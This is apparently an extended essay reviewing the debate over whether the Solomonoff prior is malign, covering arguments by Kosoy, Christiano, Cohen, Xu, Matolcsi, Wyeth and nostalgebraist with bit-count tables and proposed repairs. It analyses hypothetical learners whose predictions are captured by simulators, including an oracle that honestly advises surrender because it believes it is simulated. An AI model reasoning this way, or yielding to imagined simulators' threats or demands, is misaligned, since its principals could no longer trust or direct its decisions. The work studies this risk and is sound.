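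Kosoy worries about an AI that believes in simulators when its user has no reason to. Aumann's agreement theorem states that two people with the same prior can't knowingly disagree about the probability of an event. Two Cartesian learners don't really share a prior, because each one's hypotheses are about its own observations. Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would have to agree, so an AI could conclude that it was in a simulation only if its user should conclude the same. When she raised this idea with Christiano, she had neither a proof nor an exact statement of it, and it remains a conjecture.

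### What physicalism costs

The bridge transform can show that a world definitely runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because a closer look at the world might reveal the program somewhere. As a result, the agent can never prefer that a world run fewer programs, a constraint Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is the worst possible outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. An agent that cares about other things has to regard the destruction of everything it cares about as the worst outcome.

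Many people would disagree, since they can imagine worlds worse than an empty one. Kosoy and Appel admit that this is odd and suggest, among other possibilities, that the formalism is wrong. They think an AI with this defect would usually still do what its user wants. It would choose badly if its only options were the destruction of everything and something even worse, but by then something else must already have gone terribly wrong. They say this needs more careful analysis.

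Designers might not need to build in physicalism. Kosoy told Filan that some Cartesian agents might discover it for themselves if they have a computer that can run a short version of their own code. However, she has warned that such an agent would learn a hypothesis containing another agent, which cares about something like its own success as a hypothesis. The learner might then escape the simulators but acquire a different agent with its own goals.

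A commenter on Kosoy's review of Xu's essay doubted that programmers would have such fine control over an AI's hypotheses, since people seem to acquire their bridge rules, if they have any, through a complicated interaction of learning and experience. Kosoy replied that any code works well for some hypotheses and badly for others, so whoever writes it controls which hypotheses the AI can use. That is true in principle, but it doesn't show how to write code that favours physicalist hypotheses.

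### Honest predictions that lead to bad decisions

Matolcsi's version of the argument needs no bridge rules. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, he imagines a superintelligent oracle that always gives its honest best prediction. Neighbouring aliens are demanding territory from humans, who ask the oracle how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later if they go to war, and how likely if they give in. By any normal calculation, the humans would win a war, and the demands are unjust and would be very damaging to meet.

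But the oracle reasons that simulating only itself at a decisive moment would take little compute, so there may be millions of simulated decisions like this one for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation. It also reasons that the aliens' values are probably more common among civilisations than human values, so its simulators probably favour the aliens and will show it a disappointed president if it recommends war. It therefore predicts that the president is more likely to approve of giving in.

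Matolcsi argues that the oracle hasn't made a mistake, because most oracles in its position really are in simulations and it has honestly predicted what it will observe. The problem arises partly because the oracle and the humans have different evidence about where they are. In his example, a farmer who loses his land protests that nobody would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an oracle. The oracle agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Making the oracle assume the humans exist wouldn't solve the problem, because simulating everyone on Earth might still take few resources compared with what the simulators stand to gain.

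Matolcsi thinks the main fault is in the question. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance of being in a simulation, but the right decision is worth a million times more outside one. War is the right choice outside a simulation, while giving in earns a small reward inside one.

| Situation | Chance | Value of war | Value of giving in |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a simulation | 99% | 0 | 1 |
| Not in a simulation | 1% | 1,000,000 | 0 |
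| Expected value | | 10,000 | 0.99 |

If the president approves whenever the choice pays off, the oracle gives a 99 per cent chance of approval for giving in and a 1 per cent chance for war. A decision-maker who weights each outcome by its stakes favours war by a factor of about 10,000. A millionfold difference in stakes corresponds to about 20 bits, so the choice changes only if the odds of being in a simulation exceed a million to one.

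Simulators can't necessarily overcome this by running more simulations, because the simulations have to share resources. Suppose a civilisation divides a thousandth of its resources among a million simulations. They outnumber a real civilisation of the same size by a million to one, but each gets only a billionth of the resources, so the real civilisation's decision still matters a thousand times more than all the simulated decisions combined.

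The same reasoning protects a learner less if it uses the Solomonoff prior, which gives shorter hypotheses more weight. A single simulation that takes little compute and is in an easily described place might have the hundred-bit lead that Kosoy mentioned. The stakes in the unsimulated case would then have to be about 10^30 times larger to offset that lead.

Matolcsi applies the argument to himself. While writing about simulations, he thought there was a decent chance he was in a short one and might see "Thanks for your work" written in the sky before it ended. But he wouldn't have bet $100 on it, because he couldn't have spent the winnings. He bets more or less as though he lives in the real world, even when he thinks he is probably in a simulation.

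Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, goes further and gives up on defining probabilities by a formal prior. He thinks another formalism might remove the need to specify one's location, but he can't think of a formal prior that simulators couldn't exploit. By his reckoning, even a one-in-a-billion chance that an advanced civilisation spends a billionth of its resources on simulating people who seem to live at a turning point like ours would mean far more simulated people than real ones. For everyday questions such as whether it will rain, he uses the odds he would bet at if he assumed he wasn't in a simulation.

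This conflicts with Kosoy's hope that removing bridge rules would provide most of the protection against these attacks. However, in her theory, a selfish agent's loss depends only on the copy that fares best, so it isn't obvious that simulators would gain anything by outnumbering the original.

Stakes are also hard to account for after the learner has answered, because a figure such as 99 per cent already combines all the hypotheses, and the person who receives it can't tell how much of it comes from simulations. The learner itself would have to weight each hypothesis by its stakes before combining them. A commenter on the 2024 essay suggested designing the oracle to optimize only for giving accurate answers to its makers in the unsimulated world. Either approach requires a way to tell which hypotheses are simulations, and programs in the Solomonoff prior aren't labelled that way.

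### Simulators who offer large stakes

Matolcsi's conclusion depends on simulations being small, but simulators could make them matter more by running a very large one or by rewarding the inhabitants in the outside world. In the example, if the reward for giving in were a billion instead of 1, its expected value would be 990 million, compared with 10,000 for war.

Matolcsi acknowledges this possibility, but answers that any world large enough to offer such a reward contains even more important decisions of its own, so unsimulated decisions still matter more overall. He offers this only as a first approximation. If simulators really would provide something valuable in their own world, he considers that a fair deal that should influence the decision. But he objects to a civilisation giving up everything just because its oracle expects to observe a satisfied president.

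Simulators can also make threats. Commenters on the essay compared the problem to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to torture vast numbers of simulated people. Someone who multiplies tiny probabilities by huge harms may find the demand hard to refuse. One commenter argued that the simulators' demands should cancel out, because without evidence they are as likely to want one thing as its opposite. Matolcsi replied that nearly all simulators would want people to hand power to an AI that works out what simulators value and serves those values.

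Threats are especially hard to test for a learner that chooses its own actions, because if it always avoids the action that supposedly leads to disaster, it never finds out that the prediction was false. In her running notes, *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy argues that anyone who studies which civilisations might run simulations would need to commit in advance not to give in to blackmail from them.

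### Judging policies by their consequences

In his exchange with Kosoy, Christiano suggested a more general way to take account of what matters. An agent would start with a utility function, which measures how good each outcome is, and choose actions by their expected utility. It would use Solomonoff induction only to work out how its decisions are connected with what it values. Something like the universal prior would still determine how much each world counts, but the agent's own observations would have no special importance. Malign hypotheses might then dominate its predictions of what it will see next, but not its estimate of how much good it can do.

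In the alien example, the agent would compare two policies across every world in which its program receives this data. Going to war loses a small reward in the simulations but keeps a large territory in the real world. Kosoy replied that this resembled updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that would have looked best before it made any observations. She considers her theory a precise version of that idea, with an extra rule about what the utility function can depend on.

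The proposal needs a utility function that simulators can't influence. Christiano warned that if an agent learns what to value by applying Solomonoff induction to its experiences, for example by watching a person, it becomes vulnerable again, with or without bridge rules. Kosoy and Appel see a similar danger in letting each hypothesis specify how its physics relates to the things the agent values. That specification would be a new kind of bridge rule, and simulators could arrange their world to make the rule short. Kosoy and Appel avoid this problem by defining value in terms of which programs a world runs.

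A commenter on LessWrong proposed that an AI could learn its values while assuming it isn't in a simulation. Copies inside simulations would learn whatever the simulators wanted, but the real AI would learn the right values. For this to work, the AI would again have to separate hypotheses that involve simulators from those that don't.

### Whether better decisions can make up for corrupted beliefs

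Commenters on Wyeth's post disagreed about whether any decision theory could help. One suggested that a learner could refuse to do what simulators want, because simulators would bother only with learners that give in. If the simulators can predict that a learner will refuse, they have no reason to simulate it, so the learner should give very little weight to the hypothesis that they are simulating it.

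Another commenter objected that a decision theory needs a description of the situation, and the learner gets that description from its beliefs. If the learner had a malign prior, its model of the world might start predicting terrible results for every action but one, and the learner wouldn't necessarily notice that simulators were making a demand. Any suspicion that its beliefs were misleading would come from the same prior.

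The objection seems right for a learner that can see only its model's predictions. A policy of refusal is more promising if the learner can examine the reasons behind those predictions and recognise when one depends on what someone hopes to make the learner do. Even then, refusal deters only simulators who can predict it. It also requires a theory of what would have happened if the learner's program had chosen differently, and the commenter who proposed the policy acknowledged that nobody has formalised one.

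Xu describes a collective version of this idea. If people refuse to make decisions with the Solomonoff prior because it is malign, civilisations that reason in the same way may refuse too. Nobody would then gain by trying to influence the prior. The arrangement fails if some civilisations don't notice the danger or can't coordinate. It could also fail in a world with enough computing power for people to start using a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discovered it.

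### Choosing the universal machine at random

A simpler proposal in Xu's essay tries to stop simulators from finding a favourable target. Xu estimates that 20 to 30 bits of the anthropic update come from simulators targeting learners whose universal machine gives the simulators' own world a short program.

Designers could use very precise historical data to choose the machine, for example by turning a long record of exact weather measurements into a number that picks a machine from a list. Simulators would have to reproduce that history in detail to find out which machine the learner uses. If this took too much computation, no civilisation could count on the 20 to 30 bits, and perhaps none would try to influence the decision.

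The list of machines would have to be long, because choosing among a thousand can remove at most about 10 bits, and removing 30 would take about a billion machines, each favouring different civilisations. Some worlds, such as Conway's Game of Life, may have short programs on almost any sensible machine, and designers wouldn't want to include machines so strange that the learner predicts badly. Randomising would also leave the 10 bits that Xu attributes to targeting important decisions, and whatever simulators save on bridge rules.

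Xu notes that the proposal assumes precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe. Simulators who already run a faithful copy of our world to predict a camera's data would get the weather records without extra computation. The proposal would mainly hinder those who rely on approximations.

It also assumes that civilisations can't coordinate. Xu thinks they might manage this through acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate by working out what the others would agree to. If a thousand civilisations, each favoured by a different machine, all pushed for the same compromise, it wouldn't matter which machine the designers' data selected.

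## The reply that simulators gain too little prior weight

Choosing the universal machine at random, like the other repairs, is worthwhile only if simulators would otherwise have an advantage. Some sceptics doubt that they would. A hypothesis that contains a meddling civilisation has to specify things that the intended hypothesis leaves out. If specifying them takes more bits than the simulators save, the intended hypothesis keeps most of the weight and the learner is safe without any repair.

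Both sides argue from estimates of program length, which nobody has proved correct. The main theorem that bears on these estimates relates different universal machines, and it makes the estimates less certain.

### What each hypothesis has to specify

| Item | Intended hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| World | Our physics and starting conditions | The simulators' physics and starting conditions |
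| Agents | Nothing | Civilisations that choose to interfere, out of all that arise |
| Output | A bridge rule for this particular camera | A channel the simulators can control |
| Target | Nothing beyond the bridge rule | This camera, out of all the simulators' targets |

The anthropic update keeps the simulators' entry for the target short.

In a 2021 exchange with Michael Cohen about the 2016 post, Christiano illustrated the comparison with deliberately arbitrary figures. He took a world's physics as given and considered every rule that could be added to print some output. He supposed that a fraction 2^(−1000) of those rules print what one particular camera on Earth records, while a fraction 2^(−600) print data from the highest-energy events in the universe. A civilisation that can stage such events starts with a 400-bit advantage. Its message also has to be about this camera, so if it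 spreads its effort evenly over, say, 2^100 targets, it loses 100 of those bits. The malign hypothesis then has the greater prior weight if the simulators' world and motives take fewer than 300 bits more to specify than our world does.

Cohen pointed out that simulators still lose prior weight if they choose fewer targets, because a civilisation that imitates a single camera will almost certainly pick the wrong one.

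X4vier criticised the channel early on, in the 2018 LessWrong post *Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign*. One argument was that a program would need an awkward rule to read any channel a civilisation could control, because most simple rules start printing at the beginning of time, before anyone is alive to influence the output. Christiano replied that a rule for reading a camera on Earth is just as awkward.

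X4vier replied that a tie isn't enough, because the bridge rule accounts for nearly all the length of the intended hypothesis and the simulators must do better than that. Christiano thought they would, because they can pick whichever channel is least awkward, have a good idea which universal prior their targets use, and can concentrate on important decisions without the program having to define importance. X4vier accepted this.

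*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers two more problems with channels. The first is that most of a universe is too far away for any one civilisation to reach, so the simplest places to read from may be beyond its control. Xu replies that honest programs also need complicated reading rules, and that a rule can start reading late without becoming much longer, because some huge numbers have short descriptions. The second is that a rule might read a cell at every tick of the world's clock, too fast for anyone to keep rewriting the cell. In that case, Xu expects the simulators to use the simplest channel they can control.

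### Sixteen bytes against a megabyte

Xu also estimates the length of a program for a whole civilisation, using Conway's Game of Life as the example. The rules of Life take 6 bytes in the shortest version Xu found, though a friend who writes such programs estimates that it contains closer to 4 bytes of actual information. A starting pattern takes 8 bytes, with one bit for each square of an 8-by-8 grid. A rule that reads one cell at long intervals takes perhaps 2 more. The total is about 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.

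The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest of these. The estimate assumes that at least one of the roughly 2 × 10^19 patterns on an 8-by-8 grid, placed on an otherwise empty board, eventually leads to intelligent life. Xu's evidence is that a 10-cell pattern can grow forever and that a 12-cell pattern in HighLife, a close relative of Life, copies itself, but neither is anywhere near a civilisation.

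Xu compares the 16 bytes with the information in the learner's data. By the time a learner makes an important decision, its observations show that its world contains observers who have discovered the Solomonoff prior, use a particular version of it, and are about to decide something important. Xu guesses that this information amounts to at least a megabyte, so every program that still fits the data is at least a million bytes long. Specifying a civilisation would take at most a thousandth of that, which leaves plenty of room to specify one that cares about this decision.

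This comparison proves less than it seems to, because a short program can print a megabyte of data, such as the digits of pi. If our physics and a bridge rule fit in 1,000 bits, the intended hypothesis takes 1,000 bits however much data the camera produces, apart from any random bits that both hypotheses must include. A civilisation that takes 128 bits to specify would then leave 872 bits for aiming at this learner, but one that takes 8,000 bits would already exceed the intended hypothesis's total. Xu acknowledges that the reasoning may be backwards.

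There are many potential simulators, however, and Xu notes that the argument needs only one suitable civilisation, so most can be too complicated or uninterested. That civilisation only has to be simple compared with other programs that predict equally well, not in absolute terms.

### The same world on a different machine

All these lengths depend on the universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) calls the choice of machine a big open question with no answer in sight. If two hypotheses differ in length by 50 bits, switching to a machine that changes program lengths by a few hundred bits could make the longer one the shorter.

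Xu's example suggests that differences of this size are realistic. Besides the 6-byte version of Life, Xu mentions versions of 32, 39 and 96 bytes. The longest is 720 bits longer than the shortest, a difference greater than the simulators' lead in Christiano's illustration.

Xu uses the shortest version because simulators can target learners whose machines can describe the simulators' world briefly. If a learner's machine needs 96 bytes to describe Life, any simulators in Life would probably ignore that learner, but it might be an ideal target for the inhabitants of some other world. We therefore can't conclude that a learner is safe from an estimate for one world on one machine.

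### Cohen's count

Cohen broke the malign hypothesis into separate items and estimated how many bits each would take.

| What the program needs | Cohen's estimate | Cohen's range | Christiano's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 | A machine with 2 to 4 internal states can probably run a world with life |
| The machine prints nothing before they can control it | 18 | 10–30 | A camera's data also start late |
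| They guess correctly how the machine's output works | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 | They can write to many channels at once |
| They choose to copy data that matter to decision-makers | 15 | 8–35 | This and the choice to deviate are one decision |
| They choose to deviate | 5 | 1–12 | Agents who copy the data would presumably also deviate |
| Total for the simulators | 96, later 81 | | A few tens of bits |
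| An honest program that finds important data directly | 30 | 18–100 | A program that finds the simulators' messages is simpler |

Each range is a 50 per cent interval for the estimate Cohen thought he would reach if he spent an hour on the question and wrote up his reasoning, so it doesn't show how far the figure might be from the truth. He left out the bits a program needs to get beyond trivial output such as endless 0s, because they would add equally to both sides.

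Cohen assigns 18 bits to a silent machine because he thinks most simple programs start printing long before life evolves. A program that waits for a civilisation needs some way to recognise one. Cohen reduced his estimate for the channel from 40 bits to 25 after Christiano asked him to think of it as the simplest channel an advanced civilisation could easily control.

In 2016 Christiano gave an estimate far more favourable to the simulators. He thought that, among programs that do anything interesting, those with simulators might have more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, which corresponds to 20 to 30 bits. Cohen objected that this estimate counts civilisations that want to control their world's output, when it should count only those that succeed, which by his original estimates takes 96 bits.

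### An anthropic update without any agents

Cohen's strongest argument is that an honest program could beat the simulators using their own strategy. Their advantage comes largely from targeting data that matter to somebody, and a program could do that directly. It would run through the programs in the universal prior, keep the data streams on which important decisions depend, and print one of them with probability proportional to its weight. If one stream in 2^30 matters, this program gives each of those streams 2^30 times its weight in the universal prior. Simulators who target the same streams do no better, and the honest program contains nobody who wants to deviate.

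Both programs aim at the same set of streams, so they have the same chance of hitting this particular camera's data, and the bits needed to single out the camera cancel. The comparison then depends on whether defining "data that matter to decision-makers" takes fewer bits than defining a world whose inhabitants decide to produce such data. If it does, the honest program has more weight than the simulators, and the learner's predictions stay honest even if the intended hypothesis has less weight than either.

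Christiano anticipated this reply in 2016. The honest program has to contain a description of the universal prior, and he thought this would take far more bits than describing a world with life. Even a simple interpreter, a program that runs other programs, is much longer than the simplest universes one can write in the same language.

Cohen answered that the simulators face the same difficulty. They can't study other worlds without computers, so their own world must be able to support computers of any kind. He expected simple laws to give rise to computation at least as often as to life.

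However, Cohen also said he didn't know how to write the honest program, and only presumed it would be short because the concept seemed simple. His estimate of 30 bits is less than four characters of text, and the program would have to recognise important decisions in any possible world. Even after adding the bits he left out, the estimate looks optimistic, though the 18 bits for evolving a civilisation may be optimistic too.

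### Scanning for messages

In 2021, Christiano argued that any program that scans worlds for important decisions has a simpler version that scans them for something a civilisation could make on purpose. The simpler program might look for the sequence that appears most often, or the one written in the most energetic events, rather than for people who use the universal prior. Simulators can work out which patterns such programs would look for and put their message in those patterns. This argument doesn't depend on the length of an interpreter.

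This program scans many possible worlds until it finds one that contains the right kind of message, so it doesn't need separate bits for agents to evolve, for the machine to stay silent, and for the agents to guess the channel.

Cohen agreed that the change would save a significant number of bits, but his first impression was that the two scans would be within 8 to 15 bits of each other. A world might contain several conflicting messages, so the program would need a rule for choosing or combining them. It would also need a rule for turning physical marks into 0s and 1s.

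He also warned against assuming that a narrower search takes more bits to describe. "Scan for primes" is probably a simpler instruction than "scan for numbers with fewer than six factors", even though every prime has fewer than six factors. Important decisions could likewise be easier to define than the broader class of patterns a civilisation might make.

Cohen and Christiano did not resolve the disagreement. It concerns the lengths of two programs that neither of them had written, so both relied mostly on intuition. Christiano's case seems stronger in one respect, because the simulators can adapt their message to whatever pattern is easiest to describe, while the honest program can't change the decisions it has to find.

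### How reluctant the simulators can be

Cohen assigned 15 bits to a civilisation choosing to copy important data and 5 bits to it choosing to deviate, which means that about one civilisation in a million does both. Christiano found this fraction surprisingly low but not indefensible, and thought it depended on how expensive the project would be.

Cohen separated the two choices because he expected most civilisations that try to control their output to be trying to survive. They might believe that they exist only because someone is running their program to predict data, and that a wrong prediction would make that person stop, ending their existence. His 5 bits mean that 31 out of 32 such civilisations keep predicting honestly. Christiano thought the civilisations' fear was mistaken, because nobody runs all the programs in the universal prior and a decision-maker only reasons about them.

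Christiano also argued that simulators could dominate the prior even if many civilisations were reluctant to take part. Suppose the malign hypothesis has 1,000 times the weight of the intended one, or about 99.9 per cent of the total. If only half as many civilisations take part, its share drops to 99.8 per cent. With a lead of 40 bits, a participation rate of one in a billion would still leave the simulators 10 bits ahead. Their motives therefore decide the outcome only when the other factors nearly balance.

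Cohen compared acting with a low probability to buying a 1 per cent chance of a pair of shoes, which reduces the cost and the benefit by the same factor. Christiano replied that influence isn't proportional to prior weight, because a hypothesis that already dominates can lose half its weight and still dominate. He accepted that this argument could fail if other simulators were competing for the same data.

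In 2018, X4vier objected that the project would take a lot of resources. Simulators would have to search many universes for important uses of the prior, and might also have to simulate their own universe to find a suitable channel. They might prefer to spend those resources simulating happy copies of themselves. Christiano thought the simulators' job would be easy enough, but he agreed that the question was complicated and that his 2016 post hadn't argued the point.

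He expected the search through universes to be less of a problem than cases in which accurate predictions require an exact simulation of history. If such a simulation takes too much computation, the prior might be benign for real data. But even if most universes lacked the computing power, a few very large ones could run it.

Christiano was confident about the channels but mainly unsure whether any sophisticated civilisation would want to use them. That depends partly on whether the learner's reasoning about simulators tracks what they actually do. If their actions can't affect its conclusions, they have no reason to act.

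### Why Wyeth changed his mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth explains that discussions at a conference changed his view that a learner with the universal prior reasons correctly. On that view, if the learner takes the simulation hypothesis seriously, people should too, and there is no attack to worry about. He now thinks a Solomonoff learner would be surprised to find itself inside a robot, and that this misplaced surprise could make it too willing to believe in simulators.

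Wyeth compares this to an old style of argument for God: you were unlikely to be a conscious being rather than a rock, so perhaps a conscious creator made the universe and takes a personal interest in you. He had assumed that a preference for simple hypotheses would rule out such reasoning, but now thinks a Solomonoff learner would take it more seriously than people might.

Wei Dai's comparison of Predictoria, the learner's world, with Adversaria, the simulators' world, suggests that the simulators could have a large lead in prior weight. Dai imagines Adversaria running a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once, each a full-scale physical replica with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. If the two worlds have the same physics, each replica should have about as much weight as the real planet, so together the replicas would outweigh it by about 40 bits. Dai expects the number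 of replicas to more than make up for the civilisations that are unwilling or unable to build them. If each participating civilisation built a trillion replicas, the weights would be equal even if only one civilisation in a trillion took part.

Those 40 bits depend on how a program points to a replica. If it gives a position in space and time, every replica adds another position that may be as easy to specify as the real planet's. If it uses a description such as "the first replica Adversaria built", the other replicas need extra bits to tell them apart, so building more replicas adds little prior weight. Wyeth told a commenter that running a trillion simulations of someone certainly doesn't make the hypothesis a trillion times as likely as running one.

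He also saw a limit to how many bits simulators can save by targeting only thinking beings. Adversaria's laws lead to a universe full of intelligent life, so anyone who has those laws needs few extra bits to define intelligence. In effect, an honest program could run Adversaria to get a definition of intelligence, then use it to search Predictoria. This saving therefore can't be much larger than the length of Adversaria's laws, which the simulators' own hypothesis must also include. The argument resembles Cohen's, with a whole alien universe serving as the definition.

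Wyeth then lists what Adversaria would need for the attack to work.

- Its laws and starting conditions must be simple.
- Intelligent life must evolve there without help from the program. If the program had to define intelligence, it could use the definition to find the learner directly.
- This must happen fairly early, because a pointer to a very late time may be long. Wyeth credits this point to Abram Demski, another alignment researcher.
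- The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other possible worlds, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They must have enough computing power for many simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with other simulators, whom they might be unable to predict.

The attack also depends on Predictoria. It must be computable and preferably simple, or Adversaria's inhabitants will have to run far more simulations. Someone in Predictoria must also be able to reason about Adversaria, at least roughly, to be influenced by what Adversaria's inhabitants want.

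Some of these obstacles add bits to the malign hypothesis, while others make it less likely that a civilisation will attempt the project or succeed. Wyeth gives no figures for any of them, so we can't add them up. Xu's reply about large numbers may weaken the objection about late times, since a civilisation that survives long enough could wait for a moment with a short description. The objection about motives is harder to dismiss, although the attack could still work with reluctant simulators if Dai's figure of 40 bits is right.

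Even if a world met every requirement, Wyeth wouldn't expect it to have a very large advantage over the alternatives, and he expects any advantage to shrink as data arrive.

### Whether rival simulators cancel out

If many civilisations try to influence the same decision, their efforts might cancel out, because on average as many should push in one direction as in the other. They can foresee this, so they may decide not to try.

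Xu doubts that the rivals would be so evenly matched. Weight falls so quickly with program length that a civilisation whose program is 10 bits shorter than its nearest rival's would dominate. Civilisations with different values also care about different decisions, so few may seriously compete over any one decision.

Even a hundred equally powerful rivals could share the influence. Xu suggests that each could act with a probability of 1 per cent and would lose less than 7 bits by doing so. If they decided independently, exactly one would act about 37 per cent of the time, none would act about as often, and two or more would act the rest of the time. They might also use acausal trade to agree on a common goal. Christiano expects simulators to do this, but he told X4vier that this was a minority view.

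Even if the simulators' influences cancelled out, the learner would predict badly if they still held most of the weight. Suppose they hold 99.9 per cent, with half of that weight predicting one outcome and half predicting the other, while the intended hypothesis gives the first outcome a probability of 99 per cent. The learner would give the first outcome a probability of about 50 per cent, which would be useless even though no simulator had steered the prediction. Competition therefore protects the learner only if it deters simulators from trying to influence predictions.

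X4vier thought the prior might stay benign because each civilisation would gain only a "pretty measly influence" after using so much computing power. Christiano disagreed, arguing that if few civilisations try to influence the prior, a newcomer has little competition and much to gain, so more will try until simulators hold a large majority of the weight.

X4vier accepted this answer too, but the answer assumes that simulators could hold a majority if enough of them took part. Competition affects how many civilisations try, but it doesn't make their programs any shorter. If all possible simulators together have a thousandth of the intended hypothesis's weight, the learner will give them only about 0.1 per cent of its total weight even if they all take part.

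A commenter on Wyeth's post raised the related doubt that simulation hypotheses are compatible with almost anything, so someone who learned they were in a simulation would learn nothing about what the simulators want. Wyeth answered that if there were only one world like Adversaria, Solomonoff induction would predict its values, although this might be difficult in practice. Wyeth added that if there were several and they failed to coordinate, their values might still be similar enough to push predictions in the same direction.

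### Which items decide the sign

Christiano's scan for messages removes most of the simulators' disadvantage in Cohen's count. Suppose Cohen's guess about the difference works in the simulators' favour, making this scan 8 to 15 bits shorter than the 30-bit scan for important decisions. It would then take 15 to 22 bits and replace the 76 bits for evolving agents, a silent machine and a well-chosen channel.

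Christiano added that a scan might look for features produced mostly by civilisations trying to influence the prior. Any civilisation it found would probably have already chosen to take part, so the program could largely skip the 15 bits for that choice.

| Bits for the simulators | Cohen's original count | Scan for messages | Scan that finds only willing civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| World and channel | 76 | 15–22 | 15–22 |
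| Choice to copy important data | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Choice to deviate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 96 | 35–42 | 20–27 |
| Result against the 30-bit honest program | 66 behind | 5–12 behind | 3–10 ahead |

The simulators go from 66 bits behind to as many as 10 bits ahead without any change to Cohen's estimates of 30, 15 and 5 bits. In the last two columns, whether the simulators are ahead depends on how much easier it is to describe a message than an important decision, and on whether the scan has already excluded civilisations that don't want to interfere. Cohen's uncertainty about individual items is larger than the final margin. A deferring learner could cope with a lead of 10 bits, so a practical defence is possible even in the least favourable column.

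This calculation assumes that a short program can find important decisions. If defining importance takes hundreds of bits, the simulators compete mainly with the intended hypothesis, and the camera's bridge rule and the simulators' channel take the most bits to specify. Christiano's figures are 1,000 bits for the camera and 600 for the channel. With another 100 bits for aiming, the simulators lead by 300 bits if their world is as simple as ours. They would still lead by about 100 bits if only one civilisation in 10^60 took part.

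## The reply that simulators cannot predict the learner they target

The estimates that Cohen and Christiano exchanged depend on simulators knowing what to write. To keep their weight, simulators must work out what data a decision-maker in another world will see. To gain anything, they must also know which false prediction would serve them. In 2024 nostalgebraist argued that they can't do this for anyone who uses the Solomonoff prior. If so, they have no useful message to send, however short their program is.

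### The dilemma about the target

Simulators are inside a program, and no program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so they can't simulate another world in which a decision-maker uses the exact prior. They can simulate only worlds where people predict with some computable substitute.

Nostalgebraist argues that the substitute will probably give the simulators little weight. People choose a prediction method because it works in practice, so it has to produce an answer in a finite time. This requires cutting off programs that run for too long, and the designers will probably prefer fast programs even among those that finish. In effect they will use a speed prior, which penalises the simulators' slow program. Simulators could then predict the users of a speed prior but not influence them. The Solomonoff prior would still be open to their influence, but they could not predict its users.

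Uncomputability rules out an exact simulation, but a computable substitute needn't favour speed. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* prefers a learner that gives equal weight to all programs of a fixed length and stops any that exceed a fixed number of steps. Below that limit, speed makes no difference. Another commenter replied that such limits usually exclude our universe, because simulating it takes so much computation. That would make matters worse, because the limit could still admit the malign program. In the earlier example of a speed penalty, the malign program ran for 2^150 steps and the true physics for 2^170, so a limit of 2^160 would exclude only the true physics.

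Simulators can sometimes influence a learner without predicting it. One of nostalgebraist's commenters imagined a simple universe whose inhabitants can reach its centre and leave a plaque there recommending a cartoon. Anyone who simulates that universe and looks at its centre will read the plaque, even though its makers know nothing about the reader. But a plaque can't match a long run of the learner's data, as a malign hypothesis must before it can influence the learner.

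### A simulation that never catches up

Simulators want to find learners that give the simulators' own world a lot of weight. If such a learner runs its hypotheses, one of them is the simulators' world. That world contains a simulation of the learner's world, which contains a simulation of the simulators' world, and so on.

Each pass through this loop slows the simulation, because each world also has to compute stars, galaxies and other hypotheses that have nothing to do with the simulators. Suppose the inner copy of the simulators' world runs a thousand times slower than the original, and the learner reads a bit from their world in its ten-billionth year. The copy reaches that moment only when the original is ten trillion years old. By then, the simulators will have written the bit long ago and can't change it. A faster computer doesn't solve the problem, since a world that contains anything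 besides the simulation can't run a full copy of itself at full speed.

As nostalgebraist acknowledged, the simulators may be able to get round this by inferring what the learner will do without waiting for the simulation to reach that point. They might guess that the learner will keep reading a channel it has read before. Deciding what to write to that channel is much harder, because they would need to forecast events in the learner's world over an extremely long period.

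### Predicting a learner without running it

In the main reply, a commenter defended the malign-prior argument with an analogy to a government that recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. One of the experts can guess how officials will choose whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak, without building a copy of the government and hiring ten cloned experts.

Someone objected that the other nine experts can make the same guesses, so only one who is much better than the rest can steer the decision. The defender answered that one such expert is enough to show steering is possible. Even without one, some experts will be better at this game than others.

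Another commenter gave an example of predicting people's answers without modelling their thoughts. Several people must find the volume of a pyramid, and each gets different facts about it, such as its height or the areas of its faces. Because you can assume they are all perfect at geometry, you only need to know which facts each person has to work out who can find the exact volume and what range the others can narrow it down to. Simulators who knew the resources and incentives of capable civilisations might similarly work out what those civilisations would do. The commenter called this speculative and knew of no proof that it would work.

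In 2021 comments on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano suggests that simulators with enough computing power would run other worlds and pick out the learners that matter. He thinks they probably won't have enough, and would instead study the question as a scientific project for billions of years.

The learner can avoid running the simulators too. Kosoy pointed out to Christiano that it could instead reason about what they would do. The oracle in Matolcsi's *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* does this. A civilisation could build and run this AI, and it never simulates its simulators' whole world, so neither uncomputability nor the slowdown protects it.

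However, this reply changes what simulators have to influence. As Christiano noted in 2018, a learner that runs programs responds to what they print, while one that reasons about them responds to what it believes they print. Even if the difficulty of exact historical simulations kept the actual prior benign, a learner that tries to reason about the prior can't tell any better than the simulators whether a simulation would be exact, so the simulators might still manipulate the learner.

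More generally, nostalgebraist asked why, if one candidate in a search understands the search well enough to steer it, we shouldn't delete the other candidates and consult that one. The defender replied that algorithms for the same task often differ greatly in efficiency. A malign hypothesis needs a more efficient method than the learner that contains it. No such method would exist if the learner already made the best possible use of its computing power, but few algorithms do.

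### Whether small errors stay small

The defender thought it was acceptable to assume that simulators know the prior exactly. The defender argued that simulators would try to approximate it as well as they could, and that theorists often study an ideal case first and correct for the differences later. In reply, nostalgebraist drew on perturbation theory, the mathematics of problems that differ slightly from ones we can solve.

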